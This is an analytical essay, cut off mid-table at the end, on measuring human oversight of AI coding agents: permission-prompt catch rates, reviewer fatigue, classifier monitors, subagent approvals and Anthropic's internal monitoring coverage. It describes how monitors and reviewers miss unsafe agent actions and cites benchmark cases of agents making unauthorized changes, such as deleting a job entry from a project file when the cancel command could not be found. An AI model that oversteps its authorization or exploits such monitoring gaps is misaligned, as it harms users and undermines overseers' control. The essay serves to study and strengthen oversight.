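A person who decides on 90% of an agent's consequential operations may still approve nearly every bad one. Density and coverage count opportunities to stop a bad action. Estimating how many a person actually stops takes one more number, the catch rate, which is the probability that a checkpoint stops a bad action that passes through it. If an agent attempts B bad actions, a share k of them reaches a checkpoint, and the catch rate is c, then

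$$\text{expected catches} = B \times k \times c$$

Suppose an agent attempts 100 bad actions and 90 of them reach a person. With a catch rate of 90%, the person stops 81. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured in 2026, the person stops about 12. Density and coverage are the same in both cases.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode's classifier.

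| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the 800, the 6 and the totals of 143 and 937. The rest follows by subtraction. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

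With this many testers, random variation is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear how well the testers represent developers at work. They had no project or data of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a throwaway environment could do much damage, which would make them less careful than real users. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look routine. The true rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in its text and developers in its chart, so their level of expertise is also uncertain.

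The fall from 17% to 5% fits older research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which shows that repeated exposure can reduce attention, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor planted the command at a random point. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, and they may have been careless from the start.

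Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%, because auto mode's false-alarm rate on real tool calls is 0.4%. A favorable choice of commands might explain part of the gap, but 800 to 6 is probably too large a gap for that to explain all of it.

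Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic backed up the experiment with data from real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored any harm on Anthropic's ten-point severity scale. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

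These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse even though its share is lower. This reversal happens whenever the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

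Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the two groups probably differed in their users and tasks. If auto-mode sessions contained more actions, their lower figure understates how safe auto mode is. But the grader and the classifier are both models and may overlook the same kinds of harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

The 6.3% also can't be turned into a human catch rate, because many users had written allow-rules and some of the harmful actions may never have reached a person. Those actions would lower k in the formula rather than c.

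### The catch rate depends on the test

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

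They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were worth refusing, which regularly reminded participants to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command, in some cases after 50 or more other prompts. Refusal rates also varied with the type of action. In the same group, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were traveling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Approving that call is hardly a serious failure, so the 59.6% figure understates how well people protected themselves from real harm.

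Auto mode's 89% depends just as much on the test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, 128 requests whose purpose is clear but whose exact scope often isn't. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similarly named jobs must stay. They ran the requests through auto mode as it worked in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, meaning changes the user hadn't authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, so it caught 19%.

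Part of the problem was that file edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were edits of this kind. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it could delete the job's entry from a file in the folder. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unsafe actions (k = 64%) and blocked 27 of them (c = 30%), which is 19% of all the unsafe actions. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it reviewed, so leniency alone doesn't explain why it missed so many unsafe ones.

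Ji and colleagues emphasize that their benchmark is a deliberate stress test and that its rates aren't comparable with those from ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

| Who checks | Bad actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
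| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| People without software backgrounds | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | 59.6% |
| Auto mode | The paid testers' dangerous commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 83% |
| Auto mode, after strengthening | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 93% |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Unsafe actions under AmPermBench's requests | 19% |

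A catch rate therefore means little without a description of the bad actions it was measured on. AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have caught more than the classifier's 19%. They might have if they read the approval prompts, because the person who wrote the request knows which job they meant, while the classifier has to infer it.

### Why two checks by one person may count as one

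If two checks each catch 13.6% of bad actions and are independent, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.136)^2 \approx 25\%$$

Ten checks would catch 77% of bad actions if they were independent. Adding more weak checkpoints probably helps less than that in practice, because a tired user who skims a plan is also likely to skim the permission prompt that follows.

Anthropic's experiment can't show how much a second look would raise the catch rate, because each tester saw only one planted command. If every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing it, a second look by the same person would raise the rate to 25%. If instead 13.6% of the testers read every prompt carefully and the others read none, the rate would stay at 13.6%. A second look by a different person would raise it to 25% in both cases, as long as that person doesn't just trust the first.

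In the experiment, testers' decisions weren't independent of auto mode's. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Presumably some commands were harder for both to recognize as bad. Requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, whereas an independent human check would have raised it to about 953.

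### How extra prompts can lower total catches

Suppose a session has ten permission prompts, all for consequential operations, and one of these operations is bad. At the early-session catch rate of 17%, the expected number of catches is 0.17. An administrator then adds 90 prompts for harmless actions such as file reads, spread evenly through the session. Half of the consequential operations now come after the 50th prompt. If the catch rate there is 5%, the expected number of catches falls to 0.11, even though the session has ten times as many checkpoints. (The sudden drop at the 50th prompt is a simplification.)

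New prompts can still be worth adding if they cover bad actions that no person reviewed before. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 11%, k, the share of bad actions that reach a person, has to rise by more than 55% to make up for it. A rise from 40% to 70% would be enough. If k is already 70%, even raising it to 100% wouldn't make up for the lower catch rate.

Prompts can also reduce coverage, because users who get tired of them switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction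 Problem* (2026).

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't reliably help either. A second group in Yan's study first set a general rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Most of their rules were "ask", and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study wasn't designed to test this. Yan also assigned some later participants to this group without randomizing, and a session of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to develop. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated sessions with an assumed rate of fatigue, found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones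 are the ones that matter.

People don't necessarily pay more attention to the important prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A team therefore can't assume that people who read diffs carefully also read permission prompts carefully, although developers who inspected diffs did report more care with some risky types of action.

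Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. If the pattern is real, catch rates may be lowest where agents have the most autonomy.

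### Finding errors in an agent's trace

Many agents keep a trace, a step-by-step account of what they did. A person who reads it afterwards has more time and context than someone answering a permission prompt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors by reading traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can operate a web browser.

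In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The exact ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between the types of summary. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the process can encourage this mistake because it leaves out the step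 that went wrong.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links into the full trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both, 13 of 24, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

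The 54% catch rate is four times that of Anthropic's testers, but the people who achieved it spent about four minutes on each answer and knew their job was to find errors. Half the answers were also wrong, which real users would be unlikely to expect. Someone who faces 50 permission prompts can't spend four minutes on each, because that would take more than three hours.

### Bainbridge's irony and the worn-down overseer

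Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and fatigue within a session is part of that broader argument. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more an automated system does, the less its operator practices the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

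Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current AI agents make this worse in three ways. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, so repeated approval requests get in their way and they stop reading them. Over months, users also lose skills they no longer practice. A programmer who has stopped writing database queries may no longer see what is wrong with one in a permission prompt. And if developers train agents on user approvals, an approval given out of fatigue counts as a success. Training may then favor confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

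The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the first, since a fall within one session looks like fatigue and is far too quick for a loss of skill. For the second, the three authors rely mostly on studies of other automation, studies of chatbots, and self-reports from programmers. They present the training loop as a potential risk, not something they have observed. The difference between fatigue and skill loss matters in practice because a break may restore attention but won't bring back a skill. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, which fits the argument poorly and suggests that at least some people adapt.

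Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also address adaptation. The first objection they consider is that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Their reply is that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but warn that explanations can also create unjustified trust, as happened with participants' confidence in the third trace study. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that current laws and safety frameworks still require oversight.

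Proposed remedies include scheduled breaks, rotating reviewers, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Another proposal is that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. This would rule out most current use of coding agents, where the programmer who wants the task finished also approves each step.

### Measuring the quality of a checkpoint

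A company that wants to know whether its checkpoints work can measure them in several ways:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The catch rate for errors of that kind | Reviewers may learn to recognize the plants |
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A long delay may just mean the reviewer was away |
| Rejection and edit rates | Whether reviewers ever change anything | Both depend on how many proposals are bad |
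| Recovery time | How quickly people notice and repair what got through | It omits damage that nobody noticed |
| Second review of a sample | Errors among approved actions | Rare errors require large samples |

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often a checkpoint catches a bad action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends doing this for agents that depend on human approval, with the software blocking each test action before it takes effect. It adds that if the results show people approving everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate.

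The test should include legitimate requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on unsafe and legitimate requests. Results for a single reviewer are imprecise. Someone who catches 3 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Planting many more errors would narrow the interval but might make the reviewer more alert than usual.

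Recovery matters because people can sometimes undo the damage from a bad action they missed. Anthropic counted every approval of a dangerous command in its experiment as a failure, but a real user might have noticed the damage a moment later and restored a backup. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separates the time until a person acknowledges a problem from the time until they are competently in control. Someone could answer an alert within a minute but need another twenty minutes to understand what the agent has done.

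The rejection rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it proves nothing on its own. If b is the share of proposals that are bad, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer refuses anyway, then

$$\text{rejection rate} = b\,c + (1 - b)\,f$$

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, ten of them bad. One rejects nine of the bad ones and 21 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 harmless ones, perhaps because they preferred a different approach, and none of the bad ones. Both have a rejection rate of 3%, the same as Claude Code users' rate for permission prompts, but the first reviewer's catch rate is 90% and the second's is zero.

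Companies may use approval rates to decide when an agent can act alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses one practitioner's suggestion to consider allowing this for a type of action once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged, and it points out that no measurement supports the cutoff. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a 95% approval rate could come largely from habit. Companies can check approval rates against rollbacks. If people approve more and more proposals unchanged but also have to undo more actions later, they are probably reviewing less carefully, and the agent shouldn't get more freedom.

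## Parallel agents, averages and incomplete records

A company with thousands of agent runs has to summarize the gaps between checkpoints in a few numbers, and the result depends heavily on which average it uses. In the earlier example, an hour of agent work has nine gaps of one minute and one of 51. The median gap is one minute and the mean is six, but the long gap takes up 51 of the 60 minutes, so a minute picked at random will probably fall in it.

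To find the average gap around a random minute, weight each gap by its own length. The chance of landing in a gap of length g_i is g_i divided by the total time, so the average is

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\, g_i = \frac{\sum_i g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i} = \frac{9 \times 1^2 + 51^2}{60} = 43.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The average length of the gap containing a random minute equals the ordinary mean gap plus the variance divided by the mean (6 + 225/6 = 43.5 minutes), so the two averages are equal only when all gaps are the same length. A random minute falls halfway through its gap on average, so the average wait for the next checkpoint in the earlier server example was almost 22 minutes.

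| Question | Figure to use | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How long is a typical gap? | Median | 1 minute |
| How many checkpoints must people handle? | Mean | 6 minutes, or 10 per hour |
| How closely does a person follow a random minute of work? | Length-weighted average | 43.5 minutes |
| How long did the agent go unchecked at most? | Maximum | 51 minutes |

The weighted average also shows where an extra checkpoint helps. Adding one anywhere in the hour lowers the mean gap from 6 to about 5.5 minutes. Adding it in the middle of the long gap halves the weighted average to about 22 minutes, while adding it in the middle of a one-minute gap barely changes that average.

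Squaring the gaps makes this figure sensitive to outliers. A week of 400 six-minute gaps has a weighted average of six minutes. If the user then leaves the session open for a 14-hour night, the average jumps to 222 minutes. That increase is useful information if the agent worked all night, but meaningless if it finished at 6 p.m., so gaps for this purpose should usually be measured in working time or tool calls.

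### When an average moves and nobody changes

An average over all users can change because the mix of users changes. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall rate is 7%. If new users' share then rises to 90% of turns, the rate falls to 5.4%, even though no one behaves differently.

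The average can even fall when the rate in every group rises. Suppose that during the same influx, the interruption rate rises to 6% of turns for new users and 10% for experienced users. The overall rate still falls to 6.4%.

A change in the mix of tasks has the same effect. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of API tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If all calls fell into these two groups and the complex share grew from 20% to 60%, the overall figure would drop from 83% to 75%, even though the rate for each group stayed the same.

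One remedy is to hold the mix constant. With the original half-and-half split, the interruption rate in the example rises from 7% to 8%, which correctly reflects what users did. Another is to follow the same people over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracks output this way, comparing 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The engineers were not randomly assigned to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

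This problem may affect the finding in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks. Looking at hard tasks separately helps account for changes in the work, but not for changes in the staff. Anthropic roughly tripled in size over about the same period, so around two thirds of its employees were new even if nobody left. If new hires interrupt less often, as new users of Claude Code do, hiring alone would lower the average rate of intervention.

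### How many agents one person can handle

None of these averages accounts for how many agents a person supervises at once. Robotics researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described it with neglect time (N), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (I), which is how long a person then needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up a share I/(N + I) of the person's time. Since those shares can't add up to more than 1, the number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, is about

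$$F = \frac{N + I}{I}$$

For a coding agent that works for 40 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, the fan-out is 50/10, or 5. Eight such agents would need 80 minutes of review every 50 minutes, so something has to give:

| What gives | What happens to each agent | Checkpoints per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| The agents wait | It works for 40 minutes and waits for 30 before its review | 1.5 |
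| The person reviews faster | Its review shrinks from 10 minutes to under 6 | 1.5 |
| The agents keep working until the person is free | It works for 70 minutes between reviews | 0.9 |

With five agents, the density is also 1.5 checkpoints per hour of work. It is therefore the same whether a person gives each of five agents a full review or rushes through reviews of eight. To detect the overload, a company has to add up the review time needed for all of a person's agents.

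Five is also an optimistic limit because it assumes that agents never need attention at the same time. If the lengths of working periods and reviews are exponentially distributed, five agents will each wait an average of about 12 minutes per cycle, even though the person is free 20% of the time. Switching between jobs also takes time. If the person needs five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.7.

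A more capable agent doesn't necessarily raise fan-out. An agent that works twice as long may produce twice as much to review, and if the review also takes twice as long, fan-out stays the same. Neglect time can also be shorter than the time until an agent stops. If an agent misunderstands its instructions after ten minutes but keeps working for five hours, its neglect time is ten minutes.

The order in which a person answers requests also matters. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), an Anthropic engineer compares agents to children, where the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as desperate as the one with a bleeding finger. If eight agents are waiting and all sound urgent, the one about to change a production database may have to wait behind seven trivial questions. Waiting is safe only if the agent stops until it gets an answer.

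### When one agent approves another

A parent agent can relieve an overloaded person by supervising subagents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that agents now delegate dozens of tasks this way, which is part of Anthropic's reason for measuring oversight.

A parent's approval of a subagent's action is an automated check and not a human checkpoint, because no person sees the work. Suppose a parent makes 30 tool calls, 20 of which start subagents that make 50 calls each, and a person checks the job twice:

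| What the count includes | Checkpoints | Tool calls | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main conversation only | 2 | 30 | 0.067 |
| All agents, human checkpoints only | 2 | 1,030 | 0.002 |
| All agents, plus 40 approvals by the parent | 42 | 1,030 | 0.041 |

Only the middle row correctly measures human oversight. The parent's approvals may still prevent harm, but a parent running on the same model as its subagents may miss the same errors they do. It also wrote their instructions, so it is poorly placed to notice mistakes in them.

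A person who approves the parent agent's plan approves only what it spells out, and "use subagents to clean up the database" doesn't specify which tables will be deleted. If the parent passes a subagent's request to the person and waits for the answer, that is an ordinary blocking checkpoint, although the person may see only the parent's summary.

The denominator also has to include all the time that parallel agents work. Twenty subagents that run for ten minutes each do 200 minutes of agent work, even if the person is away for only ten minutes.

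### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues report that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every employee hour in August 2026. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, defines both kinds of hours. Agent hours cover interactive sessions that employees started themselves, including model time, tool time and the hours of all subagents, but exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week.

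These choices affect the ratio in different directions. If employees actually worked 50 hours a week, it would be 4.8 to 1. If shorter waits count as agent hours, agents did less work than the figure suggests. But the figure also leaves out fully autonomous agents, as *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out. The article adds that agent hours first passed human hours in March 2026, but that count included autonomous agents, so the two figures shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

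A single session can also produce six agent hours per employee hour if a parent agent and five subagents run in parallel for an hour. The employee might see only the parent's messages, so the ratio doesn't show that each employee supervises six agents.

According to the study, human attention is the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. The overloaded person with eight agents could produce that figure, but Neely (2026) objects in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that measuring idle time by the clock also makes a person who has gone home for the night look like a bottleneck. An agent that starts at 1 p.m., asks a question at 5 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. has waited for 16 of its 20 hours, or 80%, without anyone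 being overloaded.

The six includes subagents that work in parallel within one session, and long waits appear to be counted differently in that figure than in the 20% of time that agents spend working. Dividing six by 20% therefore also doesn't show that every employee has 30 sessions open.

Better evidence of overload comes from the amount of text. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in interactive sessions, at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and 250 words per minute. For non-technical staff, it would take half the work week. Hochstein gives the breakdown by department:

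| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers and researchers couldn't read the full output even if they spent all 168 hours of the week reading. One who reads for ten hours a week at 250 words a minute sees about 2.4% of it, and code and technical arguments take longer to understand than that rate allows. Much of the output probably doesn't need a reader, and 2.4% could still cover most of the consequential operations if the person knows where to look.

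Employees respond partly by building tools to manage the agents. This "meta-work" includes writing plans for agents, building dashboards and monitoring pipelines. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but this is a rough estimate because a model classified the sessions from 2,000 one-line summaries. More meta-work doesn't necessarily mean more human oversight. Hochstein lists an agent that triages other agents' requests and another that reviews their output, and both reduce the number of things a person sees.

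### 30,000 agents and about 50 human reviews a week

A month earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for AI companies to report how much AI research the AI does itself, how well they oversee agents and how they allocate computing power. Its oversight section covers agents acting on Anthropic's own systems. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) gives the figures for August. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. All agent actions went through a monitor, which blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

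Anthropic calls the share of actions that go through a monitor "coverage". Unlike coverage as used so far, this doesn't require a human decision. With so many agents and so few human reviews, the monitor must be almost entirely automated, so Anthropic's coverage could be 100% while human coverage was close to zero. The figures don't show how many actions employees approved in their own sessions.

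A rough calculation suggests that people don't review every blocked action either. If the 50 weekly reviews covered every block, the agents would be taking only 2.5 million actions a week, or about 83 for each of the 30,000 agents. That is one action every two hours if they run around the clock, and agents usually act far more often. Unless 30,000 was a brief peak, people probably see a small fraction of the blocks.

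The timing of a checkpoint also matters, because a block stops an action before it takes effect, while a person who reviews a case afterwards can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat. For this reason, Anthropic also proposes measuring the escalation rate and review latency, or how long a review takes. A review within five minutes of an action might stop a series of bad actions, but a review a week later is closer to an audit.

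Like a person's rejection rate, the 0.002% could be low either because agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. PyTorchKR notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known misbehavior, and that independent testers should try to get past it. Anthropic would have to publish that detection rate alongside its coverage.

Full coverage also depends on having a complete list of systems to cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier that should have intercepted biological risks never ran on the pipeline Anthropic used to collect feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations there. A configuration setting meant for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the classifier's log entries. An earlier risk report hadn't included the pipeline, so a coverage figure for the systems in that report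 could have been 100% throughout. Anthropic could scan conversations from the pipeline later only because it had kept the raw records. It found no misuse in those records that had given attackers practical help.

Researchers who study the automation of AI research have proposed two further metrics that bear on oversight:

- **How researchers divide their time.** Hours spent on checking agents, divided by hours of agent work, would show whether human attention keeps pace with what the agents do. If staff spend two hours checking 100 agent hours one year and four hours checking 1,000 the next, oversight has doubled in absolute terms but fallen by 80% per agent hour.
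- **How often AI systems subvert human control.** Only detected incidents enter this count, so better monitoring can make it go up. A company that reports it should also report how many actions it monitored and how many planted incidents its monitor caught.

### What the records have to contain

A company can calculate most of the metrics for parallel agents from an ordinary event log, provided that the log contains the right fields:

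| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A session ID on every action | Nobody can calculate a gap |
| The ID of the parent agent | Subagents' work disappears or looks like separate sessions |
| Start and end times for work, waits and reviews | A night away looks the same as five hours of work |
| Who or what made each decision | Rules and classifiers pass for people |
| What the person saw | Nobody can tell whether the person could judge the action |
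| The ID of the person | Overload across several agents stays hidden |
| Whether the action ran, and any later reversal | Blocked and completed actions look alike |

The reviewer's ID is easy to overlook. Eight logs with 1.5 checkpoints per hour of agent work could come from eight people or from one, and only a reviewer ID shared across the logs can show which. The ID also makes the log a detailed record of how each employee works. A company could replace names with random codes and still calculate workload.

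Anthropic handles every API request but can't reliably join separate requests into sessions. Suppose it sees 100 tool calls and finds human involvement in 73. The other 27 might each fall between calls with a person involved, or they might form one unbroken run. The share is 73% in both cases, but the length-weighted average run without a person is one call in the first and 27 in the second. The customer whose software sends the requests can usually tell the difference, so it is the better source for this measurement. It could also label all the requests in a session with the same random code, which would let the model's provider calculate the length of these runs without learning who the users are.

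Many reviews happen outside the product. A programmer may read a diff on a code-hosting site, discuss it with a colleague and then tell the agent to continue, but the agent's log records only that one short message. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown. Some of those meetings presumably include decisions about agents' work. Linking the agent's log to code reviews and approval tickets would capture some of this activity, but no log will capture all of it, so a count from telemetry is best treated as a lower bound on the number of times a person reviewed the work.

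The same telemetry can also overstate human checkpoints when it records automatic approvals as human ones, so a company can't just add a fixed correction. It could instead follow a small random sample of jobs from start to finish, ask the people involved what they looked at, and compare their answers with the log.

### What outsiders can check

Even complete records are of limited use to the public if only the company can see them. Wilmers and colleagues published aggregate figures without the underlying data, so nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the six-to-one ratio using another definition of an agent hour.

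In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards worked. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Access to examples missing from the public version of the risk report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason to be cautious about a coverage figure of 100%.

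Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't inspect the monitoring themselves, so their doubts about it are informed judgments. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

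Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the oversight figures. For checkpoint data, they could recount the checkpoints in a random sample of sessions, using a published definition, and compare the result with the company's number. PyTorchKR describes a similar check for Anthropic's figures on computing power, in which an outsider reruns the classifier on a random part of the data. A recount would let a company keep its logs confidential while someone without a stake in the result confirms the total.

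## Three workflows scored on every metric

The same workflow can look closely supervised by one metric and barely supervised by another, even when all the counts are correct. In this invented example, three online shops each ask an agent to correct a pricing mistake. Each job includes four consequential operations: changing the production database, deploying code to the live site, refunding customers and emailing them.

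In workflow A, the agent asks for permission often and the user answers each prompt in about five seconds. The refunds and the email trigger prompts, but the database change and the deployment run without one because they match an allow-rule the user wrote weeks earlier. In workflow B, the user approves a plan that is too vague to count as a decision on any of the four operations, decides on each operation when the agent reaches it, and reads the diff at the end. In workflow C, nobody looks until the agent has finished, and then someone inspects the log three times.

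| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| Minutes of agent work | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Checkpoints | 40 permission prompts | 1 plan approval, 4 permission prompts, 1 diff review | 3 log inspections |
| Human attention | 40 × 5 = 200 s | 180 + 4 × 60 + 600 = 1,020 s | 3 × 120 = 360 s |
| Consequential operations decided before they ran | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Interventions | 1 | 2 | 1 |

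Reading a log after the run fails the test for a checkpoint, because the person can no longer change what happened. A dashboard could easily count it anyway, so the first set of scores does too:

| Metric | A | B | C | Closest oversight first |
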